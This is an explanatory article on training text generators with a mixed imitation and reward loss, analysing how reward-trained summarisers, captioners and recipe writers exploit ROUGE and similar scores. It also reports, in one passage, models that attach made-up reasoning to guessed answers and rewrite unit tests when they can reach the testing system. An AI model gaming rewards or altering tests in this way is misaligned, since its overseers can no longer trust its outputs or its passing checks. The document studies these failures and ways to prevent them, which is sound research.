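# Combining maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning objectives to limit reward hacking in sequence generation

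## Training a text generator by imitation and by reward

A text generator, such as a summariser, translation system, image captioner or chatbot, takes an input and writes an output one piece at a time. Developers mainly train these models by imitation or by reinforcement learning. In imitation, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, they collect outputs that people wrote and adjust the model until it gives those outputs a high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. No scoring rule captures everything people want from a text, so a model trained against one for long enough tends to produce outputs that score well but read badly. A common remedy is to train on both objectives at once, so that imitation keeps the model closer to human-written text while it learns to score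 higher.

### Writing token by token

A text generator writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the input and the tokens written so far (the prefix) to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end-of-sequence token.

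Even a small system has an enormous number of possible outputs. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word sequences, nearly all of them gibberish.

Imitation deals with this by showing the model where the good sentences are. Each training input $x$ comes with a reference output $y^* = (y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n)$, a target sequence that a person wrote or that the developers trust for some other reason. The likelihood loss is the negative log-probability of that sequence:

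$$L_{ml} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the reference output is "police killed the gunman" and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 3.3. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the probability of each reference word at the expense of the alternatives. If the model had put 0.7 on "shot" as the second word, the loss would be the same as if it had put 0.7 on an unrelated word.

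Likelihood training works well enough that almost all later work in the field starts from it. A language model with random weights and a 10,000-word vocabulary is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 10,000 equally likely words. Ranzato and colleagues report that likelihood training reduced this number to roughly 50 for one of their models.

### Two complaints about imitation

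The formula conditions each word on the *true* preceding words, a method called teacher forcing. When the model is used, it conditions each word on the words it has just produced, including any mistakes. Because it was never trained on its own prefixes, one odd word puts it in a context that training never covered, where another odd word becomes more likely. Ranzato and colleagues named this problem exposure bias.

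An earlier fix, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the true words in the prefix with the model's own predictions during training. This helps, but the target at each position is still the reference word for that position, even if the prefix has changed. Ranzato and colleagues give an example where the reference is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, scheduled sampling trains it to write "walk" again.

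The other complaint is that researchers judged translations and summaries by scores for the whole output but trained models on a sum of word-by-word penalties that does not depend on those scores. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) add that an article has many valid summaries, since one can paraphrase or reorder sentences freely, and that the likelihood loss does not account for this. In their survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020) still list both complaints as the two standing issues with this kind of training.

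### ROUGE and BLEU

These scores mostly count the words that a candidate output shares with a reference output. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "the gunman" is a 2-gram, or bigram. ROUGE-N, a family of scores for summaries, is the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. BLEU, the usual score for translations, instead uses the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference, averaged over several values of n. It also penalizes brevity, because a very short output could otherwise score high with just a few matching n-grams.

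*ROUGE*, the 2004 paper by Lin that introduced the summary scores, compares two candidate sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" shares one of the reference's three bigrams, "the gunman", so its ROUGE-2 is 1/3. The candidate "the gunman kill police" shares the same bigram and also gets 1/3, although it reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L does slightly better because it uses the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. That series is "police the gunman" for the first candidate, three words out of four, which gives 0.75. For the second it is "the gunman", which gives 0.5, still a generous score for a sentence that means the opposite of the reference.

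Researchers adopted these scores knowing they were imperfect. Lin notes that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest for summarisers, would take over 3,000 hours of human work. He tested ROUGE by comparing it with human judgements of content coverage on systems from the 2001 to 2003 contests. The builders of those systems were not training them to maximise ROUGE, so this was an easier test of the score than using it as a reward in reinforcement learning.

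### The policy gradient

Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. This doesn't work directly with ROUGE or BLEU, because word-overlap scores depend on discrete words and jump when a word changes, so they give no useful measure of the effect of a small change. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. *Tutorial #7* from RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Canadian bank RBC, describes text generation in reinforcement learning terms: an action is the choice of the next token, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and the reward is a single number that arrives once the sequence is complete.

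The aim is to maximise the expected reward, the average score over everything the policy might write, with each output $y$ weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The reward $r(y)$ of any particular output is a fixed number, so only the probability changes when the weights do, and the gradient is $\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)$. That sum runs over all 10⁴⁰ sentences, which is hopeless. But calculus gives the identity $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting it turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

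$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ r(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The average score can be estimated from samples, in practice often from just one. REINFORCE samples an output from the model, scores it, and adjusts the weights to make that output more probable, in proportion to the score. The sampled words take the place of the reference words used in imitation. Training on prefixes the model generated itself removes exposure bias, and any scoring function can be used because the score enters the update only as a number.

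A gradient estimate from one sample is very noisy. Overlap scores are also never negative, so the basic method raises the probability of every output it samples, good or bad, by different amounts. The fix is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that samples scoring above $b$ become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. This does not bias the estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the sample, because the probabilities sum to one and the extra term therefore averages to $b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$.

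What should the baseline be? Ranzato and colleagues trained a small predictor to guess the reward in advance. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had a neater idea, which was to use the score of the model's own greedy output $\hat{y}$ on the same input. Writing $y^s$ for the sample, the reward loss becomes

$$L_{rl} = \left( r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s) \right) \sum_{t} \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

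Minimising the loss makes a sample more probable if it scores higher than the greedy output and less probable if it scores lower. If the greedy output scores 0.40, the factor in front is −0.15 for a sample scoring 0.55 and +0.10 for one scoring 0.30. The mixed loss below uses the greedy output as its baseline, although *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) reports better performance from a different baseline without extra computation.

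Training by reward raised the target scores. On a standard captioning test, the simplest model of Rennie and colleagues went from 90.9 to 106.3 on CIDEr, another score that compares a caption with reference captions. But these methods did not work when training started from random weights, because such a model almost never writes anything that earns a reward and so has little to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on any of their three tasks.

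MIXER begins with a likelihood-trained model. It then applies the reward to the last two or three words of each sequence and keeps the likelihood loss on everything before them. The boundary moves toward the start of the sequence in stages, until the reward covers the whole sequence and the likelihood loss is no longer used. Rennie and colleagues later found that captioning did not need the stages and that a likelihood-trained starting model was enough. In this literature, "reward alone" therefore usually means training on reward alone after an initial period of imitation.

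### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. An exploit is an output or pattern that does this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually goes with better text, but strong optimisation then moves the policy towards unusual outputs, where nobody has checked that the score and the quality agree.

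An invented example shows how easily a ROUGE reward can favour nonsense over a good summary. Suppose the reference output is "the council closed the bridge after the flood" and the model's greedy output is "officials shut the bridge because of flooding". The greedy output is a good summary, but it shares only one of the reference's seven bigrams. If the model then samples "the council closed the flood after the bridge", which is nonsense, that output shares six of the seven. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the factor in the self-critical loss is 1/7 − 6/7 = −5/7, which pushes the model strongly towards the nonsense and away from sensible paraphrases. ROUGE-L takes word order into account, but it also scores the nonsense higher, with six words matched in order against two for the good summary.

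Similar failures occur in practice. When Rennie and colleagues first optimised CIDEr, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains, even though their version of the score includes countermeasures against gaming. This happened because the scoring omitted the end-of-sentence marker, so an unfinished caption was not penalised. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as a reward for summaries, the outputs nearly always ran to the maximum length, often with the last sentence cut off.

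When Rennie and colleagues trained their captioner on METEOR, another overlap score, METEOR rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5, and BLEU and ROUGE-L fell too. This may be a sign of reward hacking, but it is not proof, because no human rated those captions for quality. If the model had simply learned to write better captions, all four scores would probably have risen, as they did when it was trained on CIDEr.

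Since about 2020, overlap with a reference output has no longer been the most important kind of reward. Chatbot developers mostly use a learned preference reward instead. People, or in some versions another AI system, compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Because this reward doesn't depend on a reference output, the policy can write something better than any human example. The policy also exploits this reward differently. According to Wang and colleagues, it exploits traits that tended to win approval in the comparisons, such as length, tidy formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user.

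For mathematics and programming, developers prefer a checkable reward, which is based on a mechanical test of whether the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its unit tests. This reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it covers only what the test checks. Wang and colleagues describe models that guess the right answer and attach made-up reasoning to it, and models that rewrite the tests when they have access to the testing system.

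### The mixed loss

Paulus and colleagues were summarising long news articles when they proposed the form of the remedy that most later work takes as its starting point. They expected trouble from ROUGE. A score that counts shared n-grams, they argued, says little about whether a text is readable, and a language model's own probabilities are a better guide to that. The likelihood loss trains exactly those probabilities. So they kept it running alongside the reward:

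$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ml}$$

The mixing weight $\gamma$ is the share given to the reward loss, from 0 (imitation alone) to 1 (reward alone). At each training step, the model generates a sampled output and a greedy output for the reward loss, and separately predicts the reference output word by word for the likelihood loss. MIXER phases imitation out during training, but the mixed loss does not. A Google team had used a similar sum of the two losses for translation in 2016, but Paulus and colleagues were the first to combine it with the self-critical baseline and to do so expressly for readability.

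Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$, the weight on the reward loss, to 0.9984, and describe it as a correction for the difference in scale between the two losses. The reward loss is multiplied by a factor that is often a small difference between two scores, and the likelihood loss is not, so a $\gamma$ this close to 1 does not mean that imitation has almost no influence. A mixing weight from one paper therefore means little in another that uses a different reward.

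The argument for the extra term is that it prevents exploits by keeping exploration plausible, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples. In the invented example, the likelihood loss keeps raising the probability of "bridge" relative to "flood" after the words "the council closed the", so the policy samples the nonsense less often and the reward has fewer chances to promote it. Paulus and colleagues offered a looser hypothesis, that the term would help the policy produce more natural summaries.

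An obvious objection to the mixed loss is that it gives up what reinforcement learning was meant to gain. Researchers turned to rewards because imitating reference outputs word by word penalises good paraphrases and trains the model only on prefixes from those outputs, and the mixed loss brings both problems back. There may be little to lose, though, because RBC Borealis describes the improvement of reinforcement learning over likelihood training in text generation as small. Where the reference outputs are worse than what the policy could find by itself, the likelihood term also pulls the policy towards worse outputs.

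Other researchers agree that the policy needs restraining but doubt that reference outputs are the best way to do it. One alternative is to penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model (the KL penalty, standard in training on learned preferences), which requires no reference outputs. Another is to fix the reward. Rennie and colleagues did this when their model produced captions ending in "with a". They counted the end marker as a word, so unfinished sentences lost most of their score, and the problem disappeared without a likelihood term in the loss.

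## The argument that reference outputs keep exploration plausible

The argument for keeping reference outputs in training starts from the large number of outputs a text generator could try. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at each step, and argues that this large number of options limits how much reinforcement learning can improve translation.

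A model trained on reference outputs has learned which few tokens are likely to come next in ordinary writing, so most of its samples are readable and differ in ways worth scoring. Reward training shifts these probabilities, and over many updates it can undo some of that learning. Keeping the likelihood loss during reward training counteracts this, so an exploit made of words that nobody would write in that place should stay rare and seldom be reinforced.

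Papers that use the mixed loss usually give this argument in a sentence or two. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (2023) keeps the likelihood loss because drifting away from the dataset could lower the quality of the policy's text. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) calls the stabilising effect an assumption.

*Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation* (Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of what the likelihood loss is supposed to prevent. The model wrote cooking recipes from a title and a list of ingredients. Its reward came from a second network, trained on real recipes to distinguish sentences in the right order from the same sentences reversed. With reward alone, the model soon learned to write simple texts that scored well but weren't recipes. Given the title "Chili Grits"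 and seven ingredients, it wrote only "Here." Bosselut and colleagues attributed this to the lack of any explicit encouragement to write fluently, and added the likelihood loss to preserve what the model had already learned about language.

### Why rare outputs tend to stay rare

The argument relies on a feedback loop that Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) describe in *From Language to Programs*, although the loop did harm in their experiments. They trained a model to turn instructions into short programs. One such instruction was to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. A program earned a reward of 1 if everyone ended up in the right place and 0 otherwise. A program that moved whoever wore a red shirt to position 1 could therefore earn full reward even though it didn't match the instruction's meaning.

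The model explores by sampling from its current policy, so it probably won't sample a correct program that has a low probability, and that probability stays low. A wrong program that is already likely gets sampled and rewarded, which makes it even more likely. Guu and colleagues point out that sampling every program would not remove this bias, because the gradient weights each program by its current probability. If a wrong program is 100 times as probable as the right one and both earn the same reward, the wrong one gets about 99% of their combined weight in the gradient.

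This loop helps if exploits start out rare and good outputs start out common. The reverse was true in Guu and colleagues' task, where each training example had on average at least 1,600 programs that produced the right result. Nearly all of these were misreadings, and the model usually found one of them first. Short programs were more likely to be found early because writing them takes fewer choices. The one-word recipe has the same advantage, since a model needs only a couple of unlikely choices to produce it. Guu and colleagues addressed the problem by adding randomness to the search, so that the model explored *more* widely, and by spreading the updates more evenly over all programs that earned reward.

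A recent version of the plausibility argument uses the starting model, instead of reference outputs, to identify plausible tokens. To keep a model exploring, some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading probability over more tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that, in models that write out their reasoning before answering, this bonus flattens the distribution across a huge vocabulary. It proposes confining exploration to a "policy nucleus", the tokens that the starting model already ranked near the top.

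### Ways to combine the losses

The simplest combination is to train on likelihood first and then on reward. The policy starts reward training with good samples, but nothing keeps it near the references during that stage.

MIXER, the method of Ranzato and colleagues, switches gradually from maximum likelihood to reinforcement learning by extending the reward backwards from the end of the sequence. For 15-word headlines, extending it three words at a time takes five stages. If the model has about 50 plausible words to choose from at each position, it has about 125,000 three-word endings to explore after a human-written opening, compared with 50¹⁵ complete headlines.

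MIXER beat likelihood training on all three of Ranzato and colleagues' tasks. ROUGE-2 on headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, and BLEU on German-to-English translation rose from 17.7 to 20.7. The training schedule mattered, because simply combining the two losses was not enough to get a randomly initialised model to start learning. But the schedule ends with reward alone, and the headline model trained on ROUGE scored suspiciously low on BLEU, at 5.8 compared with 8.2 for plain likelihood training. Padding would explain the drop, since BLEU penalises superfluous words and ROUGE-2 doesn't, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the headlines got worse.

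*Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data* (2018) uses a similar schedule, introducing the reward one block of text at a time. Its reward relies partly on a revised version of the target text, which is a sensible precaution when the references are unreliable.

With the mixed loss, the model keeps learning to imitate reference outputs until training ends. Usually, as in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (2018), it trains first on likelihood alone and then on a weighted sum of the likelihood and reinforcement learning losses, in the hope of raising the scores while keeping the text fluent. The idea is still used, for example in *SRFT* (2025), which trains reasoning models on demonstrations and rewards in a single stage.

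The notation for the weights differs between papers. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* weights the likelihood loss by $\alpha$, so $\gamma = 1 - \alpha$. *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* weights only the reward loss, by $\lambda$, which corresponds to $\gamma = \lambda / (1 + \lambda)$.

The size of the weight matters a lot. Bosselut and colleagues rebuilt two earlier systems for recipes with their original weights, $\gamma = 1$ for Rennie and colleagues' method and 0.9984 for Paulus and colleagues' method. Both produced text of low fluency. Bosselut and colleagues' own best models used 0.97, which gives the likelihood loss about nineteen times as much weight, relative to the reward loss, as 0.9984 does.

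Training can also alternate between updates on reference outputs and updates on reward. Researchers who train pairs of models to communicate often do this, because such pairs suffer from language drift. If the reward depends only on whether the listener understands the speaker, the two can develop a private code that no human can follow. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared several schedules on two games. In one, the speaker described an object with six properties in an artificial language. In the other, it described a photograph in English, and the listener had to pick that photograph out of ten. The researchers then tested how well the listener understood an expert speaker of the target language.

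One schedule chose between imitation and reward at random before each update, with weighted odds. Another alternated between fixed blocks of each. A third also froze the speaker during reward training, so that its language could not drift while the listener learned. The clearest finding was that using all the human examples first and training on reward afterwards worked best. In the object game, letting the models invent a language and correcting it later took far more examples.

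Lowe and colleagues attribute the benefit to enforcing two constraints, consistency with the human examples and a high reward, which together should narrow the search for the language they want. More than one answer still remains, since the 50 models they trained on the photograph game from different random starts often gave different results for the same image. The games are also weak evidence about exploration in real text generation, because the photograph game had a vocabulary of only 100 words and used a differentiable approximation instead of the policy gradient.

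*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes the combined loss as a simple remedy for language drift that works across tasks. It adds a step in which a reward-trained teacher generates a new dataset and a student learns to imitate it. In a translation game, the two remedies together did better than either one alone.

### Sampling around the reference

In all these methods, the policy generates the samples that the reward loss scores. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, or RAML, takes them from somewhere else. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, draw an altered version of the reference output and train the model to imitate that. The probability of drawing a particular version $y$ depends on its reward:

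$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto \exp\left( \frac{r(y, y^*)}{\tau} \right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the samples differ from the reference. At zero, every sample is the reference itself and the method is ordinary likelihood training. Because $q$ is fixed in advance, an output's probability under the current policy doesn't affect how often it is sampled, so the feedback loop that Guu and colleagues encountered cannot start.

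In the experiments, the reward was the negative edit distance between a sample and the reference. The procedure first draws the number of edits, then a random sequence at that distance from the reference. For a sequence of 20 tokens, more than 60% of samples are unchanged at a temperature of 0.6. At 0.9, nearly all of them differ from the reference, often by five to nine edits.

Norouzi and colleagues got their best speech recognition results at that higher setting, where the error rate on a standard test of recognising speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four runs. The gain on English-to-French translation was smaller, from 36.5 to 36.9 BLEU at a temperature of 0.85. On both tasks, more noise than that worsened the results. The models were trained from random weights, which did not work with plain policy-gradient training.

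*Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu et al., 2018) orders the methods by how much of the sequence space they explore. Likelihood training explores only the training examples, RAML explores the region around them, and the policy gradient can explore the whole space. A wider region gives more varied samples, but many of them have low reward. The paper's own algorithm starts with the narrowest region and widens it as training proceeds.

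RAML is good evidence that training near the references is efficient. It is weaker evidence that the training samples are plausible, since a sentence with several random word replacements is close to the reference by edit count and may still be gibberish. It is also a poor test of protection against exploits, because no output can outscore the reference when the reward is edit distance, so there is no exploit to find. Norouzi and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus has the same ideal policy as RAML, namely $q$. Sampling near the references instead of from the model makes training easier, but the reward still determines the ideal policy, so $q$ ranks a bad output above the reference if the reward does.

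### A choice among three continuations

An invented example shows how far the likelihood loss can limit an exploit. Suppose the model has three possible continuations after some prefix, $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the reference outputs, $a$ follows the prefix 80% of the time, $b$ 20%, and $c$ never. The reward is 0.5 for $a$ and $b$, and 1 for $c$, a bad output that the scoring rule overrates.

The model gives each continuation a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Averaged over samples, the reward loss moves the logit of $c$ by $\gamma\, p(c)\,(r(c) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's current mean reward. The likelihood loss moves it by $-(1 - \gamma)\, p(c)$.

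That last term may look odd, since $c$ never appears in the references. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains it by rewriting the likelihood loss as a policy gradient, where the reference token receives a reward of one divided by its current probability and every other token receives zero. Nothing penalises $c$ directly. It loses probability only because $a$ and $b$ gain some and the total must remain one, so the downward push fades as $c$ becomes rare.

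Adding the two terms gives

$$\Delta z_c \propto p(c) \left[ \gamma\,(r(c) - \bar r) - (1 - \gamma) \right]$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of $c$. The factor $p(c)$ sits outside the bracket, so it affects how fast the logit moves but not in which direction. While $c$ is rare, the mean reward is about 0.5 and the advantage of $c$, its reward minus the mean, is also about 0.5. The bracket is then positive when $0.5\gamma > 1 - \gamma$, which means when $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Beyond that point $c$ grows from any starting probability above zero, however small.

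It doesn't take over completely, because the mean reward rises as $c$ spreads and its advantage shrinks to $0.5\,(1 - p(c))$. Growth stops when the bracket reaches zero:

$$p(c) = 1 - \frac{2(1 - \gamma)}{\gamma}$$

| Mixing weight $\gamma$ | Final probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| 2/3 or less | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 1 (reward alone) | 1 |

So with a weight of 0.8, a model that started with almost no chance of writing $c$ ends up writing it half the time, even though every update also trained it on references that never contain $c$.

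The threshold depends on the reward. In general, a rare exploit grows if its advantage is greater than $(1 - \gamma)/\gamma$. For Paulus and colleagues' weight of 0.9984, this is about 0.0016, a tiny difference on a score from 0 to 1. The formula describes a single choice with exact gradients, which is much simpler than generating a summary, so this number is not a prediction about their system. But it suggests why 0.9984 could be too high for Bosselut and colleagues' recipes.

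RAML would not solve the problem in this example either, because with these rewards $q$ gives $c$ a probability of 58% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99% at 0.1.

### Not finding an exploit and not profiting from it

The plausibility argument conflates two claims. The first is that the policy won't find the exploit. The second is that training won't favor the exploit, because raising its probability would increase the likelihood loss more than it would reduce the reward loss.

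Whether training finds a rare exploit depends on chance and on how many samples it draws. Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.00001 per sample and works on any input. The chance of finding it in 50,000 samples is $1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{50{,}000}$, or about 39%. In a million samples, finding it is practically certain. Ranzato and colleagues' headline-generation data contained 179,414 training pairs, so even one pass with one sample per pair would give a chance of about 83%.

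A single lucky sample can outweigh the likelihood loss, even though that loss acts at every step. In the three-way example with $\gamma = 0.8$, one sample of $c$ raises its logit by about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, before multiplying by the learning rate. Each reference example lowers it by 0.2 × 0.00001. With one reference example per sample, about 100,000 of these reductions occur between samples of $c$, but they add up to only 0.2, so the logit rises overall. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the gain is 0.25 and the reductions add up to 0.5, so the logit falls. Making $c$ ten times rarer would leave both comparisons unchanged, because $c$ would be sampled a tenth as often and each reduction would be a tenth as large.

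An exploit that starts out rare is therefore delayed, but only the weight can prevent it. (Under a KL penalty, the starting probability does affect the final probability of $c$.) The delay can still be useful, because a developer who stops training early may never see the exploit. In this example, making $c$ ten times rarer at the start makes the wait before its probability rises sharply about ten times longer. But a method that relies on this delay becomes less safe as training continues.

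Reference outputs can only keep a policy away from exploits that their writers avoided. Human-written answers are sometimes padded or flattering, and a learned preference reward may overrate both qualities. If $c$ made up 10% of the references instead of none, the likelihood loss would pull its probability towards 10% and the policy would sample it often. Even at $\gamma = 0.5$, which eliminates $c$ in the original example, its probability would settle at about 17%.

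### After the model leaves the reference

The three-way example assumes a prefix that occurs in the reference outputs, and the likelihood loss trains the model only on such prefixes. In the earlier example, "the council closed the" is one of them, so the loss raises the probability of "bridge" there and lowers that of "flood". If the model samples "flood" anyway, the prefix becomes "the council closed the flood", which no reference output contains. The likelihood loss has no term for the next word, so only the reward loss directly influences what follows.

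Even samples that resemble the references in style and vocabulary almost never follow one word for word. If about 50 words are likely at each step, a typical ten-word reference has a probability of about 50⁻¹⁰, or one in 10¹⁷. Most of the reward training therefore takes place on prefixes that the likelihood loss never covers.

The argument now depends on generalisation. The same weights compute every prediction, so training the model to write "bridge" after one prefix also affects what it writes after similar ones. It is reasonable to rely on this while a sample still reads like a reference output. It becomes less reliable as the sample strays further, and a scoring rule is most likely to be wrong on strange text.

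Reward training shows the model its own failures, but if a failure receives too high a reward, the model learns to repeat it. Dai, Xie and Hovy (2018) note in *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* that RAML gives the model some exposure to imperfect outputs by training it on altered references. However, these alterations are random and may not resemble the policy's own mistakes.

The gap matters less for exploits that appear early in an output. A recipe that consists of "Here." goes wrong at the first word, and every reference output trains the model on the first word, so the likelihood loss should be good at suppressing this exploit. An exploit that develops late in a long output is harder to suppress, because by then the policy has long since diverged from every reference. A policy could also predict the references well and still exploit the reward in its own samples, so a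 low likelihood loss does not show that those samples are sound.

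## Experiments in which the mixed loss gave better text than reward alone

The best-known evidence for the mixed loss comes from the summarisation paper that proposed it. Paulus and colleagues trained one summariser three ways, on likelihood, on reward and on the mixture, and asked people to rate the summaries. The raters found the reward-only summaries much harder to read than the others and rated the mixed-loss summaries highest. Later experiments with summaries, negotiation and image captions mostly fit this result, but few of them also train the same system on reward alone, so they provide less evidence for the mixed loss than one might expect from so many experiments.

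### News summaries

The main dataset pairs 287,113 training articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with short summaries from the outlets' websites. Articles average 632 tokens and summaries 53. Paulus and colleagues first trained a model on likelihood alone. They then trained two versions from that model's weights, one on the reward loss, with ROUGE-L as the reward, and the other on the mixed loss with $\gamma = 0.9984$. Both versions began as competent summarisers, so the experiment tests whether continuing to imitate the references during reward training helps.

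The human evaluation used 100 test articles chosen at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each article with its reference summary and the models' summaries, without knowing which was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

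| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on reward alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but lowered readability by 2.6. This is a clearer case of reward hacking than the METEOR-trained captions because people judged the text. The mixed loss kept about 40% of the ROUGE-L gain without lowering readability.

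One of the test articles is about Jenson Button, a Formula 1 driver whose car failed before the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences and then becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Stray full stops follow, with an "In" and an "And" between them. This summary is the least readable of the three but has the highest ROUGE-1 score, 50.00, compared with 44.00 for the mixed summary and 41.58 for the likelihood one.

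The mixed-loss summary is in complete sentences, but one is "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain." In the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since the two collided in Belgium. The likelihood-trained summary contains a similar error about Button and Azerbaijan. In this example, the likelihood loss corrected the grammar but did not improve factual accuracy. This is to be expected, because the loss favours plausible next words, and false sentences are often made of plausible words.

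Why would loose words pay under ROUGE-L? Paulus and colleagues report a balanced version of the score, which also takes the length of the summary into account. If $m$ is the number of matched words, $c$ the length of the summary and $r$ the length of the reference, then, treating each text as one long sentence,

$$F = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Adding a word increases $c$ by 1, and also increases $m$ by 1 if the word extends the match. If the chance of that is $q$, the expected score goes up whenever $q > m/(c+r)$, which is half the current score. At a score of 0.39, an extra word raises the expected score if it has more than about a one-in-five chance of extending the match. If the reward used the same balanced version, common words such as "in" and "and" could often exceed that chance without belonging to any sentence.

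The decoding rule probably also contributed to the stray full stops and single words at the end of the Button summary. Reference summaries almost never repeat a three-token sequence, so Paulus and colleagues barred every model from doing so at test time. The end of the Button summary never repeats one, as would be expected if the model strongly favoured full stops and the rule kept forcing it to insert something else. The same rule applied to the mixed model, so the comparison is still fair.

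Paulus and colleagues found that short and truncated sentences appeared mostly towards the end of the summaries, far from any reference prefix. The mixed loss still improved the text, so what the model learned on reference prefixes evidently carried over to prefixes it generated itself, at least in summaries of up to 100 tokens.

The paper gives no error bars for the ratings. If the average rating of a summary varied between articles with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a mean over 100 articles would have a standard error of 0.15, and the difference between two such means would have a standard error of about 0.21. On that assumption, the mixture's lead of 2.86 points over reward alone in readability is far too large to be noise, but its lead over plain likelihood training, 0.28 points in readability and 0.31 in relevance, could easily be noise. The experiment is therefore good evidence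 that the likelihood loss repaired the damage from reward training, but weak evidence that the mixture beats plain likelihood training.

Paulus and colleagues also trained the three versions on New York Times articles. ROUGE-L rose from 40.41 with likelihood alone to 43.27 with reward alone and 43.10 with the mixture, so the mixture kept 94% of the gain. Perhaps the reward-only model learned fewer exploits on this dataset, so adding the likelihood loss lowered the score less. This is a guess, because nobody rated those summaries.

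The set-up is an easy test for two reasons. First, ROUGE-L compares the summary with the reference, so both losses train the policy towards the same text and differ mainly in how they treat word order and sentence structure. They would conflict if the reward favoured different content. Second, the model was a small recurrent network from 2017 that learned to write almost entirely from this dataset. Current models write far better English before reward training begins, so there is no reason to expect the same 2.86 points from them. The paper reports only one weighting of the two losses, so it doesn't show whether more weight on imitation would have worked even better.

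### What a weight of 0.9984 amounts to

The likelihood loss's share of the training signal depends on both $\gamma$ and the score difference that multiplies the reward loss. With $\gamma = 0.9984$, its share is 0.16% before the score difference is applied. Suppose ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, and the greedy output scores 0.39 and the sample 0.38. The update then multiplies the log-probabilities of the sampled words by $0.9984 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01, and those of the reference words by 0.0016, so the likelihood loss supplies about 14% of the combined weight. If the scores differ by 0.05, its share is 3%. If the scores are equal, the reward loss is zero and the model learns only from the reference.

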